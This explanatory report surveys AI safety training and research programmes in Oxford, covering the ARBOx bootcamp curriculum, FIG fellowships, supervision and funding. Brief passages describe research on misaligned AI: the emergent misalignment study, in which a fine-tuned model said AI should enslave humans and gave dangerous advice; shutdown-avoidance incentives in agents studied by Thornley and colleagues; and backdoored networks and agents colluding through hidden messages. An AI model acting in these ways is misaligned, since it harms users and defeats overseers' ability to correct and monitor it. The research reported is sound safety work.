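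| cat | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 2) |

The head outputs the average of the values, using these weights. The first number is 0.090 × 1 + 0.665 × 4 + 0.245 × 0 = 2.75, and the second is 0.090 × 1 + 0.665 × 0 + 0.245 × 2 = 0.58. Most of the result comes from "hungry", so the model's representation of "cat" now includes the information that the cat is hungry.

If the sentence continued with "slept", that word would get a weight of zero, because a head can't use tokens that come later. GPT-2 learns by predicting the next token, and without this restriction it could copy that token instead of predicting it. Participants have to write the restriction, called a causal mask, into their own code. If they forget it, the model seems to learn extremely well in training but is useless for writing text.

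### Interpretability techniques

Once participants have built the model, they can investigate what particular attention heads do. An induction circuit is a good first example because it needs only two heads. If a text mentions "Anna Petrov" and later "Anna", the model should predict "Petrov" next, even if the name never appeared in its training data.

An attention head in an early layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Petrov" is marked as following "Anna". When the model reaches the second "Anna", the query of a head in a later layer matches tokens with that record. This head gives most of its weight to "Petrov" and copies it into the prediction. The later head depends on the first head's record, so a participant who examined only one of them would not see how the model made the prediction.

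Indirect object identification is a harder case. The model has to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Ben went to the park, Ben gave a ball to" with "Anna", the name that appears only once. Redwood Research, which ran the Berkeley bootcamp that some Oxford students attended in 2022, studied this in GPT-2 small and traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads respond to the repeated name, others use that signal to reduce attention to "Ben", and a third group copies the remaining name.

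Participants test such an explanation by interfering with the model. A participant runs it on the original sentence and measures how much higher it scores "Anna" than "Ben". The participant then runs the model on a sentence with different names, saves the output of one head, and reruns the original sentence with this output in place of the head's own. If the difference was 3.5 at first and falls to 1, the head was contributing a lot. If it stays at 3.5, the head may be irrelevant, or another head may have taken over. Redwood's researchers found backup heads that do this when the usual ones stop working.

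For the fourth round, OAISI (2026) gave steering vectors as its example of a basic technique. To make one, researchers average a model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as cheerful and gloomy ones, and subtract the second average from the first. If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2), the steering vector would be (2, −1). They then add this vector to the activations while the model writes and see whether the text becomes more cheerful. This takes far less work than tracing a circuit and applies directly to large models. However, a successful vector shows only that a direction affects the model's behaviour, not how the model computes that behaviour.

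### Learning from human feedback

The second week of the 2025 round began with two days on reinforcement learning. OAISI's published syllabuses include a short introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the main methods developers use to turn a model that continues text into an assistant.

People first compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

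1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that people prefer A. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people made.

Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. But the reward model is only a proxy for people's judgement and may overrate strange answers, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

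training reward = score − β × ln(new probability of the answer / original probability)

β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.5. An answer that scores 2 and has become twice as likely as it was originally gets a training reward of 2 − 0.5 × 0.69 = 1.65. Another answer that scores 3 but has become 100 times as likely gets 3 − 0.5 × 4.61 = 0.70. The penalty gives the first answer the higher training reward, although the reward model scored the second higher.

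Like the stopping rule from Skalse's earlier Labs project, the penalty has a drawback, because it discourages new answers that are unlikely but really are better.

### Replicating a paper

OAISI set aside the last three days of the 2025 round for a project. Participants replicate "a paper or two" during the course. In 2024 and 2025, OAISI gave Redwood's study of indirect object identification as an example. In 2026, its example was emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025.

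They had fine-tuned a model on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without warning the user. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, for instance by saying that AI should enslave humans and by giving dangerous advice. After this training, GPT-4o behaved this way in about 20% of its answers to a set of selected questions, while the original version did so in none.

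To replicate the result, participants need at least two comparisons. A model fine-tuned on secure code shows whether the insecure examples matter, rather than fine-tuning in general. A model fine-tuned on the same insecure code, but for users who had asked for it (for a computer security class, for example), shows whether the apparent intention matters. Neither model became broadly misaligned in the original study. Without these comparisons, participants could easily mistake ordinary damage from fine-tuning for the effect.

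The new example, emergent misalignment, brought the course closer to current safety research because it is a way a developer could accidentally make a model dangerous. The earlier example, indirect object identification, is a harmless skill that is useful mainly for practising the methods. Studying emergent misalignment also gives participants practice with fine-tuning and judging free-form answers, which the earlier paper did not require.

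### How ARBOx shortens ARENA

ARENA's seventh round ran in London from 5 January to 6 February 2026, with an optional first week for reviewing the basics of neural networks (ARENA, 2025). ARBOx takes two weeks, compared with five for the full ARENA course or four without the optional week.

ARBOx saves time partly by having participants prepare before the course. In *deco's quick takes*, a software engineer who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as deco described a week of prerequisites before the two weeks in Oxford, apparently in the summer of 2025. Even so, deco was often the weaker partner in pair programming. The others had studied or worked in machine learning, while deco had built apps for Apple devices and was still trying to remember the basic commands of PyTorch, the software library the course uses. Patient partners made up for much of this, but gaps in linear algebra and PyTorch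 still caused deco's worst difficulties in Oxford, so deco afterwards chose to spend several weeks on ARENA's introductory material at a slower pace.

ARBOx also leaves out whole topics. The summer 2025 schedule had no day on evaluations, which test whether a model can or will do something dangerous. The former teaching assistant most missed an exercise from ARENA's evaluations material in which participants work out how a piece of research might reduce the risk from AI. Although the exercise teaches no programming, it seems a bad thing to cut from a course meant to lead people into AI safety, because someone who has learned to trace circuits still has to decide whether that work is worth a career.

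The teaching assistant nevertheless recommended ARBOx over ARENA, saying that it provides a large share of the value in much less time. ARENA's exercises come in notebooks, documents that combine explanations with code to complete, and many contain more than anyone can finish in a day. Even ARENA participants see only some of them. As a participant, the teaching assistant saw only two of the five notebooks for the last days on interpretability, and later helped others with the rest after skimming them.

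Lester, who worked on admissions and evaluation for the second and third rounds, agreed that a minority of the notebooks contain most of the value, and that many people get more than 40% of ARENA's benefit from ARBOx. But he pointed out that this matters mainly to people short of time. Someone with five free weeks would probably learn more by spending them all on ARENA. Of the 19 people who answered a survey after the summer 2025 round, 14 were happy with its length and the other five wanted it to be longer. They had chosen the course knowing it lasted two weeks, so their answers don't show what people with more time would have preferred.

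Lester also thought that much of the benefit came from confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, which probably don't increase in proportion to the number of weeks. This is plausible, since a person may need only a few days among others with the same interest to decide to change career, but learning to write reliable training code can't be shortened in the same way.

Some gaps would remain even if ARBOx were as long as ARENA. The former teaching assistant argued that ARENA's exercises are small and self-contained, with a correct answer and a program that checks it. Researchers have to decide which experiment to run, and may not know for weeks whether it was a good choice. ARENA also leaves little time for choosing training settings, cleaning data or deciding what hardware to use. ARBOx's three project days, which would total about 18 hours at ARENA's pace of about six working hours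 a day, provide some practice in making decisions. But a replication has a known result, so participants can tell when they have gone wrong.

### The rounds so far

OAISI has announced four rounds since the end of 2024.

| Round | Dates | Applicants sought | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARBOx | 6 to 17 January 2025 | Fairly strong technical background, but new to interpretability or transformers | Not published |
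| ARBOx2 | 30 June to 11 July 2025 | Postgraduates and professionals new to interpretability, and strong undergraduates | About 20 |
| ARBOx3 | Probably January 2026 | Not known | Not published |
| ARBOx4 | 28 June to 10 July 2026 | Basic linear algebra, Python and AI safety; relevant experience an advantage | Not published |

The figure for the second round comes from deco, who mentioned 19 other participants. If deco did attend that round, nearly everyone in it must have answered Lester's survey. The date of the third round is an inference from his remark that ARBOx fits into the two weeks between New Year and the start of term.

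The organisers modelled the first round on CaMLAB, a similar course run by their counterparts in Cambridge. OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx* (2024) set a deadline of 13 December for a course that began on 6 January, which left just over three weeks to select participants and arrange their travel. Applications for the second round closed five weeks before the start.

Admission may have become harder. In 2026 OAISI told applicants that many more of them met the technical requirements than it had places for. It did not publish the number of applications or places, so its acceptance rate cannot be compared with those of other programmes. It also stopped asking for people who were new to interpretability, a condition that had kept places for those who would learn most. Without it, selectors may favour the most experienced applicants.

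People from outside Oxford could apply to every round of ARBOx. OAISI has provided accommodation in central Oxford, meals and some help with travel costs in every round whose terms are known, and participants in 2026 paid nothing. ARBOx is therefore unusual for a group whose new members are meant to be mainly Oxford students. OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* (2025) particularly encouraged Oxford students to apply, but described postgraduates and working professionals as a good fit and said only that it would "consider" strong undergraduates. Labs had similarly moved away from Oxford's undergraduates. ARBOx is easier for them to attend, however, because it lasts two weeks and every round with known dates fell in a vacation.

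For the summer of 2026, OAISI planned a second stream for "generalists", people who might run projects, assess grants or explain AI risk to the public. It would require good judgement but no technical background. The organisers thought people in AI safety probably undervalued careers outside research. They planned afternoons of writing sprints, tabletop exercises and short hackathons, with sessions on forecasting and starting organisations, and a final project in which each participant would plan something new.

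OAISI had warned from the start that the stream depended on how many suitable people applied, and that anyone accepted could defer to a later round. It then cancelled the stream without giving a reason, but said that it might run one in the future. Interest may have been low, or the organisers may have found it hard to choose among applicants, because good judgement is much harder to test than knowledge of Python.

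Without that stream, people heading for policy or organisational work could still apply for the technical course. OAISI had encouraged them to apply in the first round because it believed some understanding of machine learning is useful in many AI safety jobs. They would have had to meet the same linear algebra and programming requirements as everyone else.

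## How did the Future Impact Group place people on philosophy and policy research?

FIG, one of the programmes OAISI recommends, matches part-time researchers with academics and policy specialists who want a question answered. Most of these questions require reading, argument and writing, though a few involve experiments.

### Was it a student group?

The Future Impact Group (FIG) dates from August 2023, when five research groups started as the Oxford Future Impact Group, according to The Org's profile page for Suryansh Mehta. On an early web page, FIG offered places to "top students" and people early in their careers. It particularly welcomed postgraduates, but undergraduates with relevant skills could also apply. Postgraduates, postdoctoral researchers and professionals led the groups.

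Mehta has a bachelor's degree in philosophy, politics and economics and a master's in economics, both from Oxford, according to Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and now employs Mehta. It is unclear whether Mehta was still a student when FIG began, but Mehta had already moved from research on global health grants to AI safety. Mehta and Luke Dawes, FIG's managing director, date that move to around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Dawes came to FIG after teaching AI governance to officials and serving as an Australian diplomat in Tehran. FIG was a programme for students, but unlike OAISI, it may never have been run by them.

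### How a placement works

A project lead first describes a question, the background a fellow needs and what the fellow should produce. Applicants choose among these projects, and both FIG and the lead interview promising applicants.

Fellows then work on the question for 12 weeks. For spring 2025, Future Impact Group's *Our Fellowship* lists a commitment of 5 to 10 hours a week and says fellows get coworking sessions, guest speakers, career guidance and help with problems in their projects.

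| | FIG fellowship | Full-time Labs project |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per person | 60 to 120 in spring 2025, at least 96 from winter 2025 | About 480 |
| People on one question | One or a few | Usually three to five |
| Intended result | Blog post, summary, memo, event or paper | Paper |

A fellow has 96 hours, less than two and a half working weeks, while a full-time Labs team of four had 20 times as much. Many leads therefore asked for something smaller than a paper. In spring 2025 Patrick Butlin, a philosopher at Oxford, wanted a summary of 8 to 15 pages for his own research. He could use a good summary even if the fellow never published anything, whereas a Labs team's goal was to produce a paper.

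Some listings did not fit the format. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, wanted at least 15 hours a week from people who had co-authored a conference paper. METR, which measures what AI models can do, was mainly looking for full-time staff.

### Philosophy for Safe AI in Oxford

One of the Oxford groups was Oxford Philosophy for Safe AI. Each eight-week term, its members worked on a short project in teams of two to five, for 5 to 10 hours a week. They met weekly to work together and discuss problems. The organisers expected most members to have small projects of their own, not just to assist a senior researcher.

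All four project leads (Adam Bales, Andreas Mogensen, Brad Saad and Elliott Thornley) were philosophers at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at the university. Saad's projects concerned whether AI systems could be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake. Thornley was using decision theory, the study of how agents choose, to predict how advanced AI systems would behave and to find ways to make them accept being turned off.

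An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction from people, including shutdown. Corrigibility is hard to achieve because, whatever a system's goal is, it can usually do more towards it by continuing to run. Thornley proposes training agents to care about what they achieve in a given time but to have no preference about how long that time is. The resulting papers are part of Thornley's wider research and were not necessarily FIG projects, but they address the kind of question that fellows worked on.

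Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested the idea on simple agents that collect coins on a small grid. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown. Suppose an agent can reach a coin worth 2 in the normal time, or a coin worth 4 if it presses the button first. An ordinary reward would teach it to press the button every time. The researchers instead ran the agent through the same grid repeatedly and gave it, for each coin,

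reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could have collected in the running time it chose, i is the number of the current run, a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same running time, k is the number of possible running times, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Dividing by m removes the advantage of running for longer, because the better coin earns 2/2 = 1 without the button and 4/4 = 1 with it. Taking the smaller coin after pressing the button earns only 2/4 = 0.5, so the agent still has a reason to do well in the time it has.

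The first part of the formula discourages repetition. Let λ be 0.9 and k be 2, and suppose the agent leaves the button alone on its first run. If it leaves the button alone again on the second run, the exponent is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the reward is about 0.95. If it presses the button, the exponent is −0.5 and the reward is about 1.05. The agent would gain by alternating, but it cannot remember its earlier runs, so its best policy is to press the button at random half the time and then take the best coin within reach.

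These agents learned to do roughly that, but the researchers trained and tested each one on a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. Using two training methods, the agents collected on average 74% and 75% of the coin value available in their chosen time. They scored 0.75 and 0.77 on a scale where 1 means an even split between short and long runs. An agent that chose one running time on 79% of its runs would score about 0.75. A language model that picked from written options did better on both measures, with 100% of the coin value and a score of 0.96.

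On the unseen grids, agents trained to be indifferent to shutdown collected 11% to 18% more of the available value than agents trained with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from learning the training grids too closely.

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent can treat its shutdown time as a coin toss without resisting shutdown half the time. In the real world, they say, an agent can only make an early shutdown more or less probable. They argue that an agent that has no preferences about timing and meets some other plausible conditions will never give anything up to change those probabilities, and resisting shutdown would require giving something up. The coin experiments cannot confirm this, because their agents choose their running time exactly and have nobody to resist.

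In spring 2025 Thornley offered fellows several further questions about corrigibility, including whether developers could control agents by making them impatient and whether corrigibility is a better aim than full alignment. Another question, whether it is ethical to train an agent to allow shutdown, overlaps with Saad's subject. If an AI system had interests, it might have an interest in continuing to run, and training it not to care about that could wrong it.

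Other projects divided the question of AI sentience, the capacity of an AI system to have experiences that feel good or bad, into parts that a fellow could finish. Butlin's summary was to cover what philosophers have written about whether desires, emotions or the ability to plan affect how we should treat a being. Butlin's second project was to design cheap experiments on whether language models have stable preferences. Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, wanted help with a model to estimate the probability that an AI system is conscious, which involved comparing attention and learning in AI systems, people and animals.

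### From Oxford to a remote programme

By spring 2025, FIG had dropped Oxford from its name and become "remote-first". It still held some events in person, including a research residency in spring 2024 where participants presented their work. FIG had supported work on topics as far from AI as global health, but Mehta and Dawes now limited it to AI policy and the philosophy of safe AI.

The Future Impact Group's programme had become large, with about 16 projects in philosophy and AI sentience and another 15 in policy listed for spring 2025. It is unclear how many fellows it accepted. The policy projects included measuring the growth of an economy in which AI systems do much of the buying, and finding out whether companies release AI models later in Britain and the European Union than in the United States. In another, fellows would write two short memos a week for Google DeepMind, each due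 within days.

Many of the supervisors were still at Oxford. Five leads on the philosophy list worked at the Global Priorities Institute, and Robert Trager of the AI Governance Initiative offered three policy projects. The others worked at universities, companies and research organisations in several countries, and a group that met every week in one city would have found it hard to include them.

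FIG raised the minimum commitment to eight hours a week for the next round, which had a deadline of 19 October 2025, according to *FIG Winter 2025 Fellowship*. The listings site andpurpose.world described that round as open to people anywhere in the world and listed AI sentience as a third subject alongside policy and philosophy.

Opportunities for Youth's *Digital Minds Career Development Fellowships 2026* (2026) announced funded fellowships from Longview Philanthropy, in collaboration with FIG, for people who want to work on AI consciousness and welfare. Applicants needed to have a mentor already, so the fellowships pay for time to study but do not include matching people with supervisors, which had been FIG's main service.

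### One project, from question to paper

Lewis Hammond, who had supervised the Labs project on collusion, led a spring 2025 project called "Agentic Inequality" with Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind. They asked what would happen when people delegate decisions to AI agents and some have stronger agents, or more of them, than others. Stronger agents might out-negotiate or exploit weaker ones, possibly in ways that regulation would miss. Hammond and Gabriel warned that the project was still loosely defined and would best suit someone with research experience. They hoped it would lead to a paper and a blog post.

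The fellowship began in April 2025, and *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) appeared in October. The paper acknowledges support from FIG and the Cooperative AI Foundation, where Hammond is a co-director. Matthew Sharp and Omer Bilgin may have been the fellows, since they are listed before the two project leads, but the paper does not say who the fellows were. Three of the four authors gave an Oxford affiliation, even though the round was remote.

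The original question already included the strength and number of agents, which became the paper's dimensions of quality and quantity. The paper's third dimension, availability, was new and means whether someone can get a useful agent at all. A person may have legal access to one but be unable to afford it, or find that it works badly in their language.

The dimensions can offset each other. Several modest agents may outperform one excellent agent if they approach a task differently, but near-identical agents repeat each other's work, so each additional one soon adds less. A rich user who runs a thousand copies of an agent may therefore get much less than a thousand times the value of one copy.

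Sharp and colleagues argue that this inequality differs from unequal access to computers or the internet in two ways. First, someone with many agents is more like an employer with a large staff than a person with a better tool. Second, agents compete directly with one another. For example, a tenant's agent could bargain with the landlord's agent over the rent, whereas a faster computer would only help the tenant write the landlord a letter.

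The answer was more balanced than the question, which had stressed the danger that "might makes right". The paper also describes how agents could reduce inequality, for example by filling in benefit forms for people who cannot pay an adviser. One proposal it considers promising is that justice requires every citizen to have access to a good enough agent. It leaves open how much inequality is acceptable beyond that, and notes that societies already tolerate large differences in access to lawyers.

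The paper is a framework with no experiments or new data, so it cannot establish whether agents are widening or narrowing existing gaps. It suggests what researchers could measure to find out, such as how agent use varies with income and how free and paid agents differ in performance. That is a reasonable result for a part-time project on a vague question, but it took longer than the fellowship. The paper came out about six months after the start and was still being revised in August 2026.

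### Access and supervision

People with jobs abroad could take a FIG placement without quitting or moving to England. They could not do the same at LASR Labs, which is full-time and in London. Money is still a barrier, because only a few projects on the spring 2025 lists were advertised as paid. Mehta's own project, writing memos for donors, paid £30 to £50 an hour. But 96 unpaid hours spread over evenings are much easier to manage than an unpaid full-time summer.

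Experience became the more important barrier. Most leads in spring 2025 preferred postgraduates, and several wanted people who needed little help. Lucius Caviola, who studies public attitudes to AI sentience, asked for fellows who needed only "minimal guidance". Saad Siddiqui and Isabella Duan, whose project concerned international commitments on AI, wanted fellows who could work with minimal supervision. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI planned to give most feedback in writing, about once a fortnight. Brad Saad, however, tentatively planned weekly meetings, as in the Oxford group.

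Anderljung's fellows would get feedback once a fortnight, after 10 to 20 hours of work, while full-time Labs participants worked about 40 hours between their weekly one-hour meetings with supervisors. The fellows would therefore get feedback more often relative to the amount of work they did. An experienced researcher who wants to write independently may lose very little by getting feedback fortnightly instead of weekly.

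Beginners probably lose more by working remotely, because a supervisor is only one source of help. Labs participants had teammates working on the same question all day, and those in London could also ask researchers at nearby desks. A remote fellow who misunderstands the question in the first week may not find out until the third, when a sixth of the fellowship is over.

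## Who supervised, housed and paid for this work?

University of Oxford academics and doctoral students supervised many of the projects, mostly as individuals, but the university did not run any of these programmes. The groups used university rooms when somebody could arrange them. Most of the money on public record came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

### Supervisors from the university

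At least two of the five people who supervised Labs projects in 2023 were at Oxford. Joar Skalse and Lewis Hammond were doctoral students in computer science there, while Francis Rhys Ward was at Imperial College London. AI Safety Hub announced the five by name only, without crediting any department or the professors supervising the doctorates, so nothing suggests that the university had agreed to provide anyone's time.

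Doctoral students are convenient supervisors. They know the recent literature, and they often have more questions than they can answer in one thesis, so a team of four can take on one of the others. But a reference from a doctoral student has less influence than one from a professor, and doctoral students cannot offer participants a place in a laboratory. They also leave, so a programme that relies on them has to find new supervisors every few years.

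FIG used more senior project leads. At Oxford they included philosophers at the Global Priorities Institute and Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They held university posts, but FIG recruited the fellows and arranged the placements. The initiative also lists two people involved in FIG, Matthew Sharp and Saad Siddiqui, as research affiliates. Sharp was first author of the paper on unequal access to AI agents, and Siddiqui led a FIG project on international commitments. It is unclear whether either joined the initiative through FIG or FIG through the initiative.

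One of OAISI's organisers, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, is a doctoral student who studies how agency emerges in reinforcement learning. According to OAISI, he belongs to the Department of Computer Science and Magdalen College. The group can ask him for advice or a room, but his role does not make it part of the department.

### Rooms and desks

The Department of Computer Science did at least provide a room. OAISI advertised its Thursday project evenings there, and in the summer of 2025 it planned to resume them that autumn. An undated OAISI notice listed them in the Americas Room at Merton College instead. Rohan Selva-Radov, who helped run the group and took project proposals by email, was an undergraduate at Merton, so the group probably got the room through a member's college. Such an arrangement costs the group little or nothing, but it can end when the member graduates.

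OAISI also has access to desks at Trajan House, an office building in central Oxford. When the building was being refitted, the university leased about half of it and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, leased the rest. The university's half was for the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, which needed more space, according to the University of Oxford's *Trajan House*. Both institutes have since closed.

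The charity has run the office since August 2025. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Trajan House current goals and updates* describes assigned desks in rooms of three to seven people, spare desks for visitors and independent researchers, and a cafeteria that serves lunch every day. The main occupants are the Centre for Effective Altruism and Forethought, a research organisation. People from OAISI and several grantmakers, including Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic Ventures, also work there.

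This is a considerable benefit for a small student group, because organisers can ask experienced researchers questions over lunch and the building has room for larger events. The fourth round of ARBOx took place there, according to OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx4* (2026), and OAISI has also held sessions there to help students apply to summer programmes. But the landlord is a charity with its own view of which problems matter most, and some of the people who eat lunch in the building decide who gets grants.

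OAISI's clearest formal connection with a part of the university was through a conference. TAIS 2026, a free one-day meeting on technical AI safety, took place on 14 May 2026 at the Examination Schools, a university building on the High Street. *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026* (Technical AI Safety Conference, 2026) lists the AI Governance Initiative and a company, Noeon Research, as partners and MATS as the sponsor. OAISI supplied volunteers. The hall could hold 300 people, including speakers and staff, and anyone could watch most of the talks online.

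Students who helped would have been around speakers from Google DeepMind, several universities and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They could also have heard some disagreement. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, argued in a talk that large language models are "not the way to alignment", while other speakers discussed how to test and regulate such models. OAISI's part was modest. Noeon Research handled the registrations, and the partners' own researchers filled much of the timetable.

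### Routes run by faculty

Oxford students can also do AI safety research without joining any of these groups. The Oxford Witt Lab, led by Christian Schroeder de Witt, offers projects to third- and fourth-year computer science undergraduates and to master's students in advanced computer science. The work counts towards their degrees. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Witt Lab Projects* promises "regular, close supervision" and encourages students to aim for publication.

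The lab's subjects overlap with those of Labs. It studies what it calls undetectable threats, such as neural networks with a concealed fault that an attacker can trigger, or AI agents that coordinate through hidden messages. Hammond, who supervised the Labs project on collusion, co-wrote *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, one of the papers the lab recommends to students. The lab's other projects examine the limits of interpretability, the behaviour of AI agents that carry out cyberattacks or defend against them, and whether simulations of interacting agents predict how the agents will behave in the real world.

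Students at the lab have won a prize for the best master's thesis and a best paper award at a workshop, and several have published at leading conferences. Like LASR Labs, the lab reports its successes but not how many students it has supervised, so their records are not enough to tell which format works better.

A degree project has some practical advantages over a summer programme. Students don't have to give up paid work for it, because it is part of their course. They also usually have more time to try another idea if the first one fails, and examiners have to read the result even if no conference accepts it. But a student has to be on the right course. An economist or a philosopher can attend an OAISI project evening or apply to FIG, but cannot submit a computer science project for credit. The lab welcomes proposals from motivated students but warns that it receives too many requests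 to answer everyone, so expert time seems to be scarce inside the university as well.

Graduates can apply to the Technical AI Governance programme for funded doctoral studentships and research fellowships. Technical AI governance means using technical research to support laws and other rules, such as by working out how a regulator could check what a company's model can do. The programme belongs to the Department of Engineering Science and works closely with the AI Governance Initiative, which pays for its posts. TSG Lab is a research group that works in the same area. Its *Vacancies* describes the programme as one of the few ways to get full funding for such research at Oxford, and especially recommends it to overseas students worried about fees. The lab accepts doctoral students from engineering, computer science and a training centre for autonomous systems. It also offers dissertation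 projects, internships and reading groups to current Oxford students.

The programme has grown quickly. In November 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025) announced a new cohort of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in technical AI governance. In September 2026 the university advertised for a full-time programme officer on a three-year contract, whose duties would include supporting students, preparing grant proposals and organising events (University of Oxford, *Programme Officer*, 2026). Student-run groups rely on volunteers or one employee for much of the same work.

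Research posts in the programme offer limited job security. A senior researcher would have a one-year contract, with a possible second year, and a salary of £49,119 to £58,265, according to the University of Oxford's *Senior Researcher in Interpretability and AI Safety* (2026). Newcomers to the field can now earn about as much per week in London, where LASR Labs' stipend for early 2027 is £15,000 for 13 weeks, equivalent to £60,000 a year. The Oxford researcher is probably still better off overall, because a stipend usually comes without a pension or paid holiday.

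### The published grants

Open Philanthropy published five entries for grants to the organisations in Oxford, and two of those entries cover two grants each. The money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who give through the foundation Good Ventures. Some of the entries appear on the foundation's site.

| Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose | Published by |
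|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Hub | $203,959 (two grants) | September 2022 | Start-up costs, and contractors for AI safety projects | Open Philanthropy |
| Catherine Brewer, for the OxAI Safety Hub | £10,540 ($11,622) | Probably autumn 2022 | Support for the new student group | Open Philanthropy |
| AI Safety Hub | £37,359 ($47,359) | After September 2022 | Labs | Open Philanthropy |
| Oxford Future Impact Group | $219,133 | December 2024 | Research mentorship programme | Good Ventures |
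| OAISI | £23,575 ($30,520, two grants) | Second grant by September 2025 | Access to a shared office in Oxford | Good Ventures |

The dates are less certain than the amounts, because none of the five notices gives an award date. The notice for Labs mentions earlier support in September 2022, which dates the start-up money. The date for FIG comes from *Future Impact Group — Research Mentorship Program*, an entry on Longterm Wiki, a site that collects information about grants. The exchange rate suggests that the student group's grant dates from the autumn of 2022, when the group had already been running for more than half a year. Open Philanthropy converted the £10,540 at about $1.10 to the pound, and sterling fell that low only that autumn.

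An earlier notice from Open Philanthropy listed OAISI's office grant as £14,500, so the second grant must have added £9,075. Neither version of the notice names the office, but it was probably Trajan House. In 2023 Open Philanthropy also gave £244,000 for an office in Oxford to the Effective Ventures Foundation, which operated Trajan House at the time, according to Open Philanthropy's *Effective Ventures Foundation Office Space 2023* (2023). If this grant and OAISI's were for the same building, Open Philanthropy helped to pay for the office and then paid a student group's fees to use it.

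The five entries add up to about $513,000. Most of that went to AI Safety Hub and FIG, which had staff and ran research programmes. The two student groups in the strict sense, the OxAI Safety Hub and OAISI, received $42,000.

OAISI's counterpart, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, received £164,884 from Open Philanthropy, seven times OAISI's published total. The Cambridge grant covered salaries, events, fellowships and retreats, while OAISI's covered only the office, so the difference in funding does not show how the groups compared in size or reputation.

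In March 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended £4,251,555 over four years to set up the university's own technical AI governance programme, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025). That is 180 times OAISI's total, and more than ten times what all the student groups and programmes in the table received together. The gap is unsurprising, since doctoral studentships and research salaries last for years, but it shows that most of the funder's money for AI safety in Oxford has gone to the university's programme.

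The main other funder on record is the Long-Term Future Fund, which gave Julia Karbing $60,000 for student internships in 2022. It also gave grants to some of the supervisors. Bergal and colleagues list two grants to Ward, worth $8,655 in total, for a doctorate at Imperial and for building a community of researchers. Derek Shiller, later a FIG project lead, received $11,000 for work on consciousness in computers. Ondrej Bajgar received $11,579 for two years of a doctorate in AI safety at Oxford. None of these grants appears in the student groups' own finances, though the groups benefited if the money gave supervisors more free time.

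The table is certainly incomplete. OAISI has hired an employee, paid facilitators by the hour, and housed and fed visitors on its bootcamps. Even a modest full-time salary for a year would exceed the £23,575 it received for its office, so it must have had other income. Some grants may never become public. In the 16 months covered by the report from Bergal and colleagues, 52 recipients of Long-Term Future Fund grants, worth $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to publish reports on them.

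A grant's stated purpose can also mislead. Caleb Parikh, one of the fund's managers, pointed out that organisations with flexible money tend to request grants for their most attractive project, then spend the money this frees up on something else. He was writing about a company's workshop in Japan, and estimated that considerations like this cut the value of the grant to about a quarter. The problem is probably smaller for a student group with almost no other money to move.

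### How much the groups depend on one funder

Open Philanthropy directly provided 90% of the $573,000 in the table and the grant to Karbing. The remaining 10% was not fully independent of Open Philanthropy, which supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 and employed the fund's chair, Asya Bergal. Unpublished grants could change these figures, but without substantial support from elsewhere, OAISI and FIG would have to make serious cuts if they lost Open Philanthropy's funding.

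The fund's managers saw the dependence as a problem and were trying to reduce it. Open Philanthropy helped by offering $2 for every $1 that small donors gave, up to $3.5 million. The offer could bring in new donors, but while it lasted, two-thirds of the money raised through it came from Open Philanthropy.

When money ran short in 2023, participants in that year's Labs round went unpaid. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to effective altruist causes, had collapsed in November 2022. By July 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund had less than $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending, and had put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the applications that met its standard. A programme turned down by one funder that summer would have had trouble finding another, because the shortage affected them all. AI Safety Hub never said that Open Philanthropy had refused it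 money for stipends, and it may not have asked.

A larger worry is that donors influence which risks students study, even without giving instructions. Open Philanthropy filed its grants to OAISI and FIG under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", a category that favours groups concerned with catastrophes. A student society about discrimination by hiring software, or about the effects of AI on wages, would have to look for money elsewhere. If it found none, it could not rent an office or hire anyone, and new students would mostly meet the funded group. Over several years, this could make one view of AI's dangers look like the whole subject.

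Oliver Habryka, another manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, raised a related concern when assessing a $22,000 grant for meetups of a blog's readers. The organisers would take money from institutions that wanted people to work on the long-term future, while the members had come to meet others and learn interesting things. Habryka feared that this could encourage organisers to be dishonest with their members. He made the grant anyway because it was small, and left the question open. The same concern applies to student societies, since many students join them for company and interesting conversation.

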